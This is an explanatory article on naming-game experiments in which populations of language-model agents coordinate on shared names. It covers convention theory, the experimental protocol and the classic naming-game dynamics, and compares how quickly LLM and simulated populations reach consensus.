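# Naming games played by populations of language models

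## What is a naming game, and how does a language model play one?

A naming game is a coordination game played by a group. Members meet in pairs, and each picks a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match, and then they move on to other partners. No member sees the whole group or is rewarded for group-wide agreement, yet the group can end up using a single name. Researchers first ran these games with simple simulated agents, to see how a shared vocabulary could arise without anyone designing it, and later with people in laboratories. Since 2024 they have also run them with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

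Each player in these experiments is an agent, which consists of a language model and a short record of that player's past meetings. The agents in a population usually all run on the same model, so they differ only in their records.

### Conventions

A name that such a group settles on is a convention. Most philosophers who write about conventions start from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which begins with what Lewis called coordination problems. Two people want to meet and hardly care where. Drivers on a two-lane road hardly care which side they keep to, as long as the others keep to the same one. Tradesmen want to accept as money whatever the others will accept. In each case, a person's best choice depends on what the others will choose, and more than one combination of choices would work. Lewis was interested in combinations that are equilibria, where nobody could have done better by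 changing only their own choice.

People can reach such a combination without an agreement by following precedent, as Lewis explained. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes, and the connection came back only if one party rang while the other waited. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back, which lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended. Having the called party ring back would have worked almost as well, as would choosing the caller by alphabetical order. But each success gave people a reason to expect the original caller to ring back next time, and that expectation gave them a reason to follow the habit. They could form this expectation without remembering the same calls. Similarly, a driver who has seen many cars in the United States keep to the right can infer that an oncoming stranger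 has had much the same experience, even if the two have never seen the same car. This matters for naming games because each agent may have a different history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sums up Lewis's analysis by calling a convention an "arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". "Arbitrary" here means that there is some other regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it. "Self-perpetuating" means that nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows these conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

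Language-model agents in the experiments described below cannot meet that last requirement, because their instructions do not mention a population. Philosophers have disputed the requirement for people too. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge clause, and Tyler Burge argued that the members of an isolated society follow a convention in speaking their language even if they believe no other language is possible. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines conventions more loosely, as "unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behavior that are collectively shared by a group". In a naming game, such a convention is a name that nearly all agents use although another would have worked as well.

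Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution was to emerge. By that measure, a name that the population settles on in nearly every run of an experiment is not very arbitrary, even if it is no more useful than the alternatives.

Aristotle used the name as his example of something that signifies by convention, since "no name is a name naturally". Most real conventions also have practical or legal support. Lewis noted that American drivers keep to the right partly because their cars have left-hand drive and partly because the highway patrol would stop them otherwise, though he thought neither fact decisive. A letter of the alphabet used as a name has no such support, which makes it useful for studying conventions. If every letter earns the same points and one still wins more often than the rest, the cause must lie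 in the agents or in the procedure. Agents are also rewarded for matching one partner, not the whole group, so any group-wide convention that appears is a by-product.

### One interaction, step by step

The protocol that Ashery and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in May 2025 follows earlier laboratory experiments with people. They ran it on four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A standard run has a population of N = 24 agents, a name pool of W = 10 letters and a memory window of H = 5, so an agent's prompt covers its own five most recent meetings. (The 2024 preprint uses M instead of H.)

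1. The simulation draws two of the N agents at random. Any two agents can meet, which makes this a well-mixed population.
2. For each of the two it assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the language model. The prompt contains the rules and that agent's own record.
3. The model returns one name for each agent. Neither prompt contains the partner's current choice, so the two choices are simultaneous in effect.
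4. The simulation compares the names. If they match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. It adds the meeting to both records: the agent's own name, the partner's name and the payoff. If a record is already full, the oldest meeting drops out.

Then the simulation draws another pair. Suppose agent 7 picks Q and agent 19 picks M. Each loses 50 points. Agent 7's record gains a line listing Q as its own choice and M as its partner's, and agent 19's record gains a line with the two reversed. The records of the other 22 agents don't change. When agent 7 next plays, probably against a different agent, that line is the only information it has about agent 19, and the line doesn't identify the partner. After agent 7 has played five more times, the line is dropped from its record.

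The score in the prompt covers only the meetings in the memory window. With a full window of five meetings, of which k were matches, the score is 150k − 250, so it ranges from −250 to +500. At an agent's first meeting, the record is empty, so the agent chooses using only the rules and the list of names.

### What the points reward

If two agents match with probability p, each can expect

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points.

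This is zero at p = 1/3. Two agents that pick independently and uniformly at random from W names match with probability 1/W.

| Names in the pool (W) | Chance of a random match | Expected payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | +25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/10 | −35 |
| 26 | 1/26 | about −44 |

In the standard game with ten names, agents that guess blindly lose 35 points per meeting on average, while agents in a population that has settled on one name gain 100 points each time. With two names, blind guessing earns points on average, so a rising score is a poor sign of agreement.

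The same formula gives the best choice for a player who wants only points. If the partner will pick a given name with probability q, picking that name earns an average of 150q − 50 points, so the best choice is whichever name the partner is most likely to pick. This holds for any reward and penalty, as long as a match scores more than a mismatch. If the partner is equally likely to pick any of the ten names, every choice earns an average of −35 points, so no name is better than another. The game starts close to this even split, so something has to make one name more likely than the others before players have a clear reason to prefer it.

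Once the population leans towards one name, each agent has an incentive to play that name. Suppose 18 of 24 agents always play Q and the other 6 always play M. A Q player meets another Q player in 17 of 23 cases and averages about +61 points. An M player meets another M player in 5 of 23 cases and averages about −17, but would average about +67 by switching to Q. However, an agent's prompt doesn't include these proportions, only five recent meetings, which may be a misleading sample.

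That calculation describes a player who maximises expected points. A language model receives the payoffs as text, and the experiment has to test whether the model's choices follow the arithmetic.

### The prompt

*The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the preprint of the same study, includes a complete example. Most of the text is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It opens by explaining that Player 1 is playing "a multi-round partnership game with Player 2 for 100 rounds". In each round, both players pick an action from a list, which in the example contains the letters F and J. If they pick the same action, both are "REWARDED" with 100 points, and if they pick different actions, both are "PUNISHED" with −50. Each player's objective is to maximise its own points, given the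 behaviour of the other. The researchers regard this last phrase as the only place where they suggest coordinating, although the payoff rule also clearly encourages it.

The history comes next, with one entry for each meeting in the memory window. Each entry gives the round number, Player 1's action, Player 2's action and the payoff. The prompt then gives the current round number and Player 1's current score. Ashery and colleagues included the payoffs and the score because language models are bad at arithmetic, and they did not want arithmetic errors to be mistaken for decisions.

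They also shuffled the list of names separately for each agent at every interaction, because language models can favour an option for its place in a list. If all agents saw the names in the same order, a shared habit of picking the first one would immediately produce perfect agreement unrelated to the history of play. Shuffling the lists separately means that this habit produces matches only at the rate of chance.

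The system prompt ends with a request to think step by step, a reminder to examine the history, and the format for the answer. In the user message, the researchers then ask which action Player 1 should play. Each agent in a meeting is "Player 1" in its own prompt. The third-person wording casts the model as an observer who forecasts or advises, and the researchers count its answer as the agent's move.

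This prompt misdescribes the game. It describes 100 rounds with one Player 2, but the partner changes nearly every time. With 24 agents, the chance that an agent's next partner is the same as its last is only one in 23. Suppose the history shows that Player 2 played Q, then M, then M, then Q. Those choices could come from four partners who each always play the same name, though the history makes them look like one partner who keeps switching. The difference would matter to an agent choosing its strategy carefully. If two players who always face each other both copy the other's last choice after a mismatch, they swap names and mismatch again, possibly forever. In a large population with changing partners, this problem mostly disappears.

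Leaving the population out of the prompt ensures that a convention that spreads through all 24 agents can't be the result of agents aiming for a population-wide convention. However, the results are about models responding to a description of a two-player game, and a model told that it was one of many might play differently.

The prompt's wording also caused some problems. In the preprint, Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent, and sometimes took an action with a negative payoff that also lowered the partner's score. To test how much their findings depended on phrasing, they tried two other prompts, one written as a narrative and one as bullet points. The bullet-point version still describes a two-player game, but it lists the payoffs case by case, omits the number of rounds, and doesn't ask the agent to think step by step.

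### How the model turns a prompt into a name

To produce a letter, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or single character), and a separate step draws one token at random from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, then at temperature T the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and as T approaches zero the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1.

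Ashery and colleagues set T = 0.5, which squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A 60 to 40 preference for Q over M becomes roughly 69 to 31. Lower temperatures sharpen the model's existing preferences, and this setting does so moderately. The researchers wanted some randomness because deployed systems usually have it. Randomness is also necessary for the game because, without it, twenty-four copies of one model with empty records would differ only in the shuffled order of their lists. If that order had no effect, they would all name the same letter at the first meeting.

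They also restricted each draw to the ten most likely tokens, mainly to keep out words that are not in the name pool. Ten tokens are just enough to cover the ten letters in the standard game, but some populations used the whole alphabet. In those runs, at most ten of the 26 letters can come up in response to any one prompt. This probably favours letters that the model already prefers, so the results for large name pools deserve some caution.

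The model must give the value first and the reason second. Models often answer better when they write out their reasoning before committing to an answer, because each new token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has just produced. Ashery and colleagues avoided this order because written reasoning can carry the model's own biases into the decision, which would make it harder to trace a bias to its source in the prompt.

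They also capped the output at six tokens, which is about enough for the opening of the answer and the letter itself, so the reason gets cut off. Although the prompt includes the words "think step by step", the model has no room to write any steps before it chooses. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how the same models would play if they could write out their reasoning first.

A large advantage of the short format is that a choice depends only on the prompt, so it can be studied outside the game. With two names and a window of five meetings, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full histories, few enough to tabulate the probability of each name for every history. With ten names there are ten billion, too many to tabulate. A table of these probabilities is a policy, and policies matter for the effects of group size, which Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later studied in *Group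 size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*.

### Checking that the models understood the game

Every letter on the list is a legal move in a naming game, so a model that had misread the rules could still seem to play normally. Ashery and colleagues therefore tested comprehension separately, by giving each model the game prompt and asking questions whose answers follow from it.

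Some questions were about the rules: the highest and lowest payoff in a single round, the allowed actions, and the payoff for a given pair of choices. Others were about the sequence of events, such as the number of the current round or what a player did and earned in an earlier one. The rest required counting how often a player had chosen a given name or working out the player's total payoff. To get realistic histories, the researchers took eight agents from an actual run (five for Llama-3-70B-Instruct), replayed their meetings one at a time with a window of five, and asked every applicable question at each step. This came to about 100 test interactions per model.

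Accuracy was nearly always above 0.8 and mostly close to 1. The exception was Llama-2-70b-Chat, which did rather poorly at counting how often a player had used a name. It often mixed up the two players or added their choices together.

This is reasonable evidence that the models could extract the rules and the history from the prompt, but weaker evidence that they used them, because a model can answer a question about the payoff correctly and still pick its letter for some other reason. The way the models' choices during play change with the history is better evidence of use.

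### Units of time and of agreement

The smallest unit of time is the interaction, in which two agents meet. To compare populations of different sizes, researchers count time in population rounds. Ashery and colleagues define one as N interactions, where N is the number of agents. Since every interaction involves two agents, each agent gets two turns per population round on average, and filling a memory window of five interactions takes an average of two and a half population rounds. Pairs are random, so some agents get more turns than others. In a population of 24, each agent has about a 12% chance of getting no turn in a given population round. The "100 rounds" in the prompt counts only the interactions of the agent receiving it, which take about 50 population rounds.

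The 2025 article reports speeds of convergence in population rounds, but it is inconsistent about the unit in one test. For the experiments in which a few agents always play a rival name, the methods section counts a convention as overturned when 95% of the past 3N interactions succeed, whereas a figure caption gives the window as "3N rounds". The caption is almost certainly a slip, because 3N population rounds would be 72 for 24 agents, and Ashery and colleagues required the whole change to happen within 30 for three of the four models. If the unit is interactions, the test covers the last 72 interactions, or three population rounds, and at least 69 of them must succeed.

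Success rate is the share of recent interactions in which the two names matched. The baseline is blind guessing, which gives 10% with ten names and 50% with two. The success rate understates how close a population is to agreeing on one name. If a share x of all choices falls on the leading name and the rest scatter, two independent choices agree on that name with probability x². A success rate of 50% in the ten-name game can therefore mean that about 70% of choices already fall on one name, and a rate of 95% means about 97.5%. The success rate doesn't show which name is ahead, so the researchers also track how often agents produce each name.

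A population reaches consensus when almost all recent interactions match on one name. Ashery and colleagues describe consensus as every agent systematically producing the same name, and they apply the 95% figure only to the tests with a rival minority. Other studies use different criteria, so times to consensus are not directly comparable across papers.

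## What does the classic model predict?

The language-model game is based on the minimal naming game of 2006, in which each agent has only a list of names and a few fixed rules, with no language model or prompt. Because the rules are simple, researchers have worked out how long the agents take to agree, how that time grows with the population, and how much a slight preference for one name changes the result. These findings are the benchmark for the experiments with language models.

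### From Steels's vocabularies to the minimal game

Luc Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995) aimed to show that a vocabulary can form through conversation, without a designer or any agent that knows the whole language. Software agents on a grid had to develop names for one another and words for spatial relations such as "front" and "left". In an example with five agents, there was hardly any agreement after 200 conversations, but after 500 all five used the same name for one member of the group. In another run, with ten agents and five possible words for a single meaning, the words competed until one displaced all the others.

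Each of these agents had at most one word per meaning and tracked how often it worked. An agent could switch words after a set number of conversations (five in the later experiments). It kept a word that had always succeeded, and the chance of a switch fell steeply once the word succeeded more than about half the time. This early version resembles the language-model game more than its better-known successor does, because its agents have a short memory of recent successes. The later *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* builds on the software games and deals with how robots tie words to what their sensors register.

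Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006) simplified the game in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. (Andrea Baronchelli also co-authored the language-model study by Ashery and colleagues.) Their agents don't record how well a name has worked or try to pick the best one. There is one object to name, and all lists start empty. Each interaction goes as follows.

1. The simulation draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
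2. The speaker utters a name drawn at random from its list. If its list is empty, it invents a new name.
3. If the hearer already has that name, the interaction is a success, and both agents delete every other name from their lists.
4. If the hearer doesn't have it, the interaction is a failure, and the hearer adds the name to its list.

An invented name never coincides with an existing one. The lists have no maximum length.

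### Four agents play to consensus

The table shows one possible game. The last four columns give each agent's list after the interaction.

| Interaction | Speaker → hearer | Name | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | A (new) | failure | A | A | empty | empty |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | B (new) | failure | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | 1 → 3 | A | failure | A | A | A, B | B |
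| 4 | 4 → 2 | B | failure | A | A, B | A, B | B |
| 5 | 3 → 2 | A | success | A | A | A | B |
| 6 | 4 → 1 | B | failure | A, B | A | A | B |
| 7 | 2 → 4 | A | failure | A, B | A | A | A, B |
| 8 | 1 → 4 | A | success | A | A | A | A |

The game takes eight interactions, or two population rounds. After the fourth interaction, A and B are tied. Agent 3 then chooses at random between its two names and picks A. If it had picked B, three agents would have held only B and one only A, and B would probably have won.

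The population reaches consensus when every agent's list contains the same single name. It then stays in consensus, because no agent has another name to say. The population always reaches consensus eventually. From any state, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time. After the first utterance the hearer has the name, so the second is a success that clears the rest of the hearer's list. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) interactions. However unlikely it is, its probability is above zero, so the chance that it never happens is zero. Baronchelli and colleagues gave this proof in 2006 and noted that it does not show how quickly the population reaches consensus.

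The guarantee of consensus depends on agents deleting names reliably. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a variant in which agents delete the other names after a success only with probability β. Below a critical value of β, at least two names survive indefinitely. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (Thompson, Szymanski and Lim, 2014) gives that value as one third. The time to consensus also depends on which agent deletes. If only the hearer does, it grows with population size as in the ordinary game, but if only the speaker does, consensus is significantly slower.

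### Invention, spread and collapse

In a large well-mixed population, the game has three phases. In the first, agents invent names. An agent invents a name only if it is the speaker in its first interaction, before it has heard any names. The chance of that is one half, so a population of N agents invents about N/2 names. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that this phase takes about ½ ln N population rounds, or about three and a half rounds for 1,000 agents.

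The names spread during the second phase. Almost every interaction fails, because hundreds of names are in circulation and the hearer rarely knows the one the speaker picks. After each failure, the hearer adds that name to its list, so the lists get longer while the number of different names stays near N/2. The success rate rises slowly as the lists begin to overlap.

Then the population settles on one name. Successes become frequent enough to delete names faster than failures copy them, so rare names disappear and the success rate rises sharply to 1. In simulations, this rise takes a number of interactions proportional to N^(5/4), while the whole game takes about N^(3/2). The rise therefore takes up a smaller share of the game as the population grows, halving when there are 16 times as many agents. In a large population, the success rate changes very little for most of the run.

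Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules treat all names alike, so a name's wording can't explain why it won, yet the population always ends up using a single name. Small chance events like agent 3's choice decide which name gets ahead, and the dynamics then enlarge its lead.

Names invented earlier are more likely to win, though. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, 2008) ran the game 100,000 times with 1,000 agents and found that a name's chance of winning fell exponentially with the time of its invention. A name invented about 150 interactions later than another (less than a sixth of a population round) had roughly 37% of the earlier name's chance. The advantage of early invention was larger in larger populations. The population still reached consensus when every agent began with a different name already on its list, so agreement doesn't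 require a head start.

### Memory and time

The number of names that agents must remember follows from a short argument. Suppose that each agent has m names when the lists are at their longest. With N/2 names in circulation, the hearer knows a given name with probability of about 2m/N. A failure adds one name to the population's memory, and a success removes about 2m. At the peak, gains and losses cancel, so

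1 − 2m/N ≈ (2m/N) × 2m.

For large N the left side is close to 1, so m is proportional to √N. Peak memory across the whole population is then proportional to N × √N = N^(3/2). At the peak, the success rate is of order 1/√N. Before the peak, the success rate grows in proportion to t/N², where t is the number of interactions, so it reaches 1/√N when t is proportional to N^(3/2).

The time from the peak to consensus is harder to derive. Baronchelli and colleagues argued in 2008 that every agent needs at least one success before the game can end. A given agent takes part in an interaction with probability of order 1/N, and the interaction succeeds with probability of order 1/√N, so the time from the peak to consensus is also about N^(3/2) interactions, up to a logarithmic factor. Their simulations show the same scaling, apart from slight oscillations around the trend.

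Consensus takes on the order of √N population rounds, where one round is N interactions, so four times as many agents need about twice as many rounds. In one simulated run with 10,000 agents, memory peaked after 620,000 interactions (62 rounds), and the agents reached consensus after 1.3 million (130 rounds). Individual runs vary a lot, and the variation in consensus time hardly shrinks relative to the average as the population grows, so a handful of runs gives an unreliable estimate of the average time.

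Foxall proved that consensus takes at least about √N rounds when N is large. The proof doesn't cover the collapse from many names to a few, so only simulations and the argument above support the matching upper limit.

### When there are only two names

The language-model experiments use a fixed name pool, so agents never invent anything. The simplest version of this has two names, A and B, and an agent can be in one of three states: it has only A, only B, or both. Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of the population in each state. If the population is large and well mixed, these shares follow the rate equations

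dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB

where t is in population rounds and n_AB is whatever remains, 1 − n_A − n_B.

Each term in the first equation corresponds to a kind of meeting. When an agent with only B speaks to one with only A, the hearer adds B and leaves the A-only group, which gives −n_A n_B. Two agents with both names always succeed, and half the time they both end up with only A, which gives n_AB². The last term comes from meetings between an agent with only A and an agent with both names. If the speaker says A, the agent with both names drops B, and if the speaker says B, the A-only agent adds it. The first outcome is three times as likely, so the A-only group gains on balance.

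Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(n_A − n_B)/dt = (n_A − n_B) n_AB.

A's lead over B grows at a rate proportional to the lead itself, as long as any agents have both names. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) explains the underlying bias by noting that each success preserves the name in the majority across the two agents' lists. An agent with both names is more likely to have its next success with the name that more of its partners know.

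An exact tie can persist in the equations, with 38.2% of agents holding only A, 38.2% only B and 23.6% both. (These are Foxall's values. Baronchelli and colleagues give 0.18 for the first two shares in 2008, and the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) gives 0.4, but neither satisfies the equations.) The tie is unstable, because any small lead grows by about 24% per round at first, doubling roughly every three rounds. In a finite population, random pairing always creates an initial lead.

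The same equations apply when two groups that have settled on different names merge. If each member starts out knowing only its own group's name, the larger group's name wins, even if the margin is tiny. In simulations of finite populations, a minority that is only slightly behind can still win by chance, but this becomes less likely as the population grows.

Foxall proved that a large population starting from the worst possible point takes about 3.12 × ln N population rounds to agree on a name. Chance first gives one name a lead of order 1/√N. Enlarging that lead until the name clearly dominates takes about 2.12 × ln N rounds, and eliminating the other name takes another ln N. The formula gives about 10 rounds for 24 agents and 29 for 10,000, but it is exact only as N goes to infinity, so the figure for 24 agents is a rough guide.

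| | Open-ended invention | Two names |
|---|---|---|
| Different names in circulation | about N/2 | 2 |
| Longest lists | grow as √N | 2 |
| Population rounds to consensus | grow as √N | grow as ln N |
| Effect of doubling a large population | about 41% more rounds | about 2 more rounds |

The two-name game is fast because agents can keep both names on their lists for a while. In the voter model, another standard model of group opinion, agents adopt the last name they heard, and a well-mixed population needs on the order of N rounds to agree. *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models* (2011) describes the voter model as an unbiased random walk, in which one name's lead is equally likely to grow or shrink. In the naming game, the lead tends to grow.

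A pool of ten names, as in the standard run of Ashery and colleagues, lies between the two columns. No agent's list can exceed ten names, whatever the population size, so the slow accumulation of √N names per agent can't happen. The time to consensus should therefore grow roughly as ln N, with a larger multiplier than for two names. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) estimates growth of order ln² N when the pool grows in proportion to the population. For very large N, this is less than the √N of the open-ended game, even though the number of names is proportional to N in both, so results from one version may not hold for the other. For any fixed pool, the safest prediction is that population size only weakly affects the time to consensus, measured in population rounds.

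### Agents with few neighbours

In many populations, agents can meet only certain others. The simplest such arrangement is a lattice, a regular grid on which agents interact only with their nearest neighbours. Each agent has two neighbours on a one-dimensional lattice and four on a square grid.

Neighbours on a lattice meet repeatedly, so they quickly agree on a name. *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* describes how this produces small clusters, each with its own name, which compete along their borders. Agents at a border may hold two names, and the border drifts at random as they settle on one. *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks* reports that the typical cluster size grows with the square root of time. On a line of N agents, a cluster has to grow to length N, which takes about N² population rounds, compared with √N in a well-mixed population. A square grid is only √N agents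 wide, so consensus takes about N rounds. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* describes a trade-off in which easy local consensus delays global consensus.

| Who can meet | Longest list per agent | Population rounds to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone (well-mixed) | grows as √N | about N^0.5 |
| Neighbours on a line | 2 names | about N² |
| Neighbours on a square grid | does not grow with N | about N |
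| Sparse random networks, with or without hubs | does not grow with N on average | about N^0.4 |

A few long-distance links remove most of the delay. A small-world network is a regular lattice in which a fraction p of the links have been rewired to random destinations. Clusters in such a network at first form and merge as they do on a line. After about 1/p² population rounds, they are large enough for the shortcuts to matter, and the population then behaves much like a well-mixed one. Baronchelli therefore regards sparse networks with short paths as the best compromise, since agents agree quickly without needing long lists. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) likewise reports that agreement takes √N rounds in small-world networks and networks with hubs, provided they have no community structure.

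When some agents have more links than others, the rule for picking pairs becomes part of the model. If the simulation picks a speaker at random and then one of its neighbours as the hearer, agents with many links are hearers more often than agents with few. If it picks the hearer first, the well-connected agents are speakers more often. Hubs, the few agents with very many links, can also accumulate much longer lists than their neighbours. These differences barely alter how consensus time grows with N.

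### A small preference for one name

So far the rules have favoured neither name. Thompson and colleagues added a fixed bias to the two-name game: an agent with both names utters A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. In their version, only the hearer deletes names after a success. Agents with only one name behave as before, so the bias has no effect on an agent that has already settled. The rate equations become

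dn_A/dt = p n_AB (n_A + n_AB) − n_A n_B

dn_B/dt = (1 − p) n_AB (n_B + n_AB) − n_A n_B.

Without a bias, p is 1/2 and the tie point has a third of the agents in each state. (It differs from Foxall's because the speaker doesn't delete.) With a bias, the balance point moves to

n_A = (1 − p)² / (1 − p + p²) and n_B = p² / (1 − p + p²).

At p = 0.6 this comes to about 21% with only A, 47% with only B and 32% with both, so a population has to favour B by more than two to one to balance a modest preference for A. In the equations, a population that starts evenly split converges on A whenever p is above 1/2, however slightly.

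In a finite population, chance can outweigh the bias, because random pairing gives one name an early lead of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. With 24 agents this lead is around 20% of the population, enough to outweigh a weak preference quite often, but with 10,000 agents it is only around 1%. Thompson and colleagues simulated the game from an even start, with twenty runs at each setting, and found that the switch from B winning to A winning became steeper around p = 1/2 as the population grew. In the limit of an infinite population, the switch is a step at p = 1/2, so any preference decides the outcome.

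*A Bayesian Approach to the Naming Game Model* (2019) shows the same pattern with a different source of bias. Its agents learn name A after four examples and name B after five. Name A won about 91% of runs with 100 agents and about 96% with 200. Swapping the thresholds reversed the result. A lopsided result in a large population is therefore weak evidence that its members have a strong preference, because a slight individual bias can make one name nearly certain to win.

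A preference strong enough to decide between two new names may be far too weak to replace an established one. In Thompson and colleagues' equations, a small fraction of agents using A cannot displace an established B for any p below 1. *The naming game in language dynamics revisited* (Lanchier, 2013) studies a stronger advantage, which makes users of the better name more likely to be speakers and also makes agents with both names more likely to utter it. Everyone starts with B except for one agent with both names. In a large well-mixed population, A has a real chance of taking over only if its fitness, the number that sets these probabilities, is more than three times that of B. At that ratio, an agent with both names utters A three times out of four. On a line of agents, a ratio of 1.053 is enough. There, the first agent with A has to convert only its two neighbours to gain a foothold, whereas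 in a well-mixed population it keeps meeting agents that use only B.

### How the language-model game differs

Any comparison with the experiments has to allow for several differences in the rules.

- The classic game has a speaker and a hearer, and it counts a success if the hearer has the uttered name anywhere on its list. Language-model agents choose simultaneously, and their two choices must match. Two classic agents that both have A and B always succeed, while two agents choosing at random between A and B match only half the time, so the two success rates don't measure quite the same thing.
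- A success makes a classic agent delete every rival name at once. A language-model agent deletes nothing on success, so in a memory window of five, one successful meeting can sit beside four that point to another name.
- Classic agents earn no points and follow fixed rules, whereas language-model agents may or may not respond to the payoffs in their prompts.
- Inventors supply the names in the original game, and an agent can utter only names that it has invented or heard. Language-model agents see the whole name pool from the start and can pick any name on it at any time. A settled population can therefore still produce a stray choice, which is impossible after consensus in the classic game.
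- The unbiased classic game treats all names alike. A language model may prefer some names before it has any history of play, and that preference can change with the contents of its memory window, unlike the fixed p of the biased version.

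## Do populations of language models agree on a name, and how fast?

Despite these differences in the rules, populations of language models usually agree on a name. Ashery and colleagues ran the standard game with 24 agents, ten letters and a memory window of five, and all four models they tested produced group-wide conventions. Populations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a name by about population round 15. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced of the four, took longer.

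Fifteen population rounds in a group of 24 agents come to 360 interactions, and each agent takes part in 30 of them on average. There are 276 possible pairs, so each pair has met only 1.3 times on average. The agents therefore can't have reached agreement by settling on a name separately with each partner.

In a single run with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly displaced the rest. The classic game follows the same course. Ashery and colleagues plotted its success rate on the same chart, averaged over 10,000 runs with the same population and name pool, and concluded that the classic game captures the behaviour of the language models. They give no measure of fit, so their conclusion rests on how similar the curves look, and the two games count successes differently. Both kinds of population move from disorder to agreement on a similar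 schedule, but agents following quite different rules could produce curves like these.

The number of runs is unclear. According to the caption of that chart, each average curve comes from 40 runs. A second chart, of the winning names under the same settings, has 40 runs for each of the two Llama 3 models but only 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Llama-2-70b-Chat. If the missing runs took place and never settled, about a third of the Claude populations failed to agree. More likely, the researchers did fewer runs for those two models and the first caption is imprecise, since they say consensus emerged in all models and mention no failures. With only two names, all 160 runs (40 per model) ended in consensus.

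### Larger populations and longer lists

Ashery and colleagues also varied the settings, but only with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Populations of up to 200 agents still reached consensus, in a similar number of population rounds. If 200 agents also need about 15 rounds, they agree after 3,000 interactions. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so most pairs have not interacted by then. The result fits the classic prediction that, with a fixed name pool, population size has only a weak effect on the time to consensus.

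Populations also agreed with pools of 2, 6 and 26 names, and pool size had a modest, uneven effect on speed. The 26-name test was probably one of the easiest despite the long list, because the pool was the whole alphabet and agents with empty records overwhelmingly picked A. All the populations in that test settled on A. The result shows that agents can agree when a long list contains an obvious favourite, but it doesn't show whether they could agree if all 26 names were equally attractive.

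### Repeat after a match, copy after a mismatch

To find out why populations agree, Ashery and colleagues tabulated how one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, chooses between the names Q and M in its first three interactions. With an empty record, it picked M 50.8% of the time. After one interaction, it repeated its name 99.4% of the time if the names had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if they had not. The researchers report similar behaviour in the other models.

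These two habits amount to the single rule of playing whatever the last partner played, because an agent that repeats its own name after a match is also repeating its partner's.

If the agents always followed this rule, they would never form a convention. After a mismatch, the two agents swap names, so the number of agents about to play each name stays the same. Matches don't change these totals either. But in about one mismatch in twenty, one agent switches and the other doesn't, so both end up with the same name and the totals change. If these exceptions favoured neither name, the totals would only drift at random.

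The race towards a single name needs agents to use more than their last interaction. By the third interaction there is some sign of this. When both earlier partners had played the same name, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose that name between 98.9% and 100% of the time. When they had played different names, it usually followed the more recent partner, but much less reliably:

| Own choices, oldest first | Partners' choices | Chance of playing the latest partner's name |
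|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 45.1% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 93.6% |
| M, M | M, Q | 84.1% |

A name that an agent has met twice is therefore more secure than one it has met once. (The unequal percentages also favour M slightly, which bears on which name wins.)

### Do agents follow their partners or their points?

An agent with a longer record could use it in at least two ways. It could choose the name its partners have played most often, or repeat the name that has earned it the best payoffs. With only two names, copying a partner can't be distinguished from trying something else after a failure. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested both possibilities with ten letters as the names. Each population had 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each agent could meet only three fixed neighbours. The payoffs were again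 +100 and −50, and the memory window was two, five or ten. The study included 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

Fictitious play is the standard model of an agent that goes by its partners' behaviour. It scores each name i as

U(i) = 150b(i) − 50,

where b(i) is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner played i. This is the expected-payoff formula from earlier, with recent partners standing in for the next one.

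Reinforcement learning, in the simple form they used, scores a name by what it has earned the agent:

U(i) = 100S(i)/n(i) − 50F(i)/n(i),

where n(i) is the number of times the agent has played i within the window, S(i) the number of matches and F(i) the number of mismatches. A name it hasn't played scores 0.

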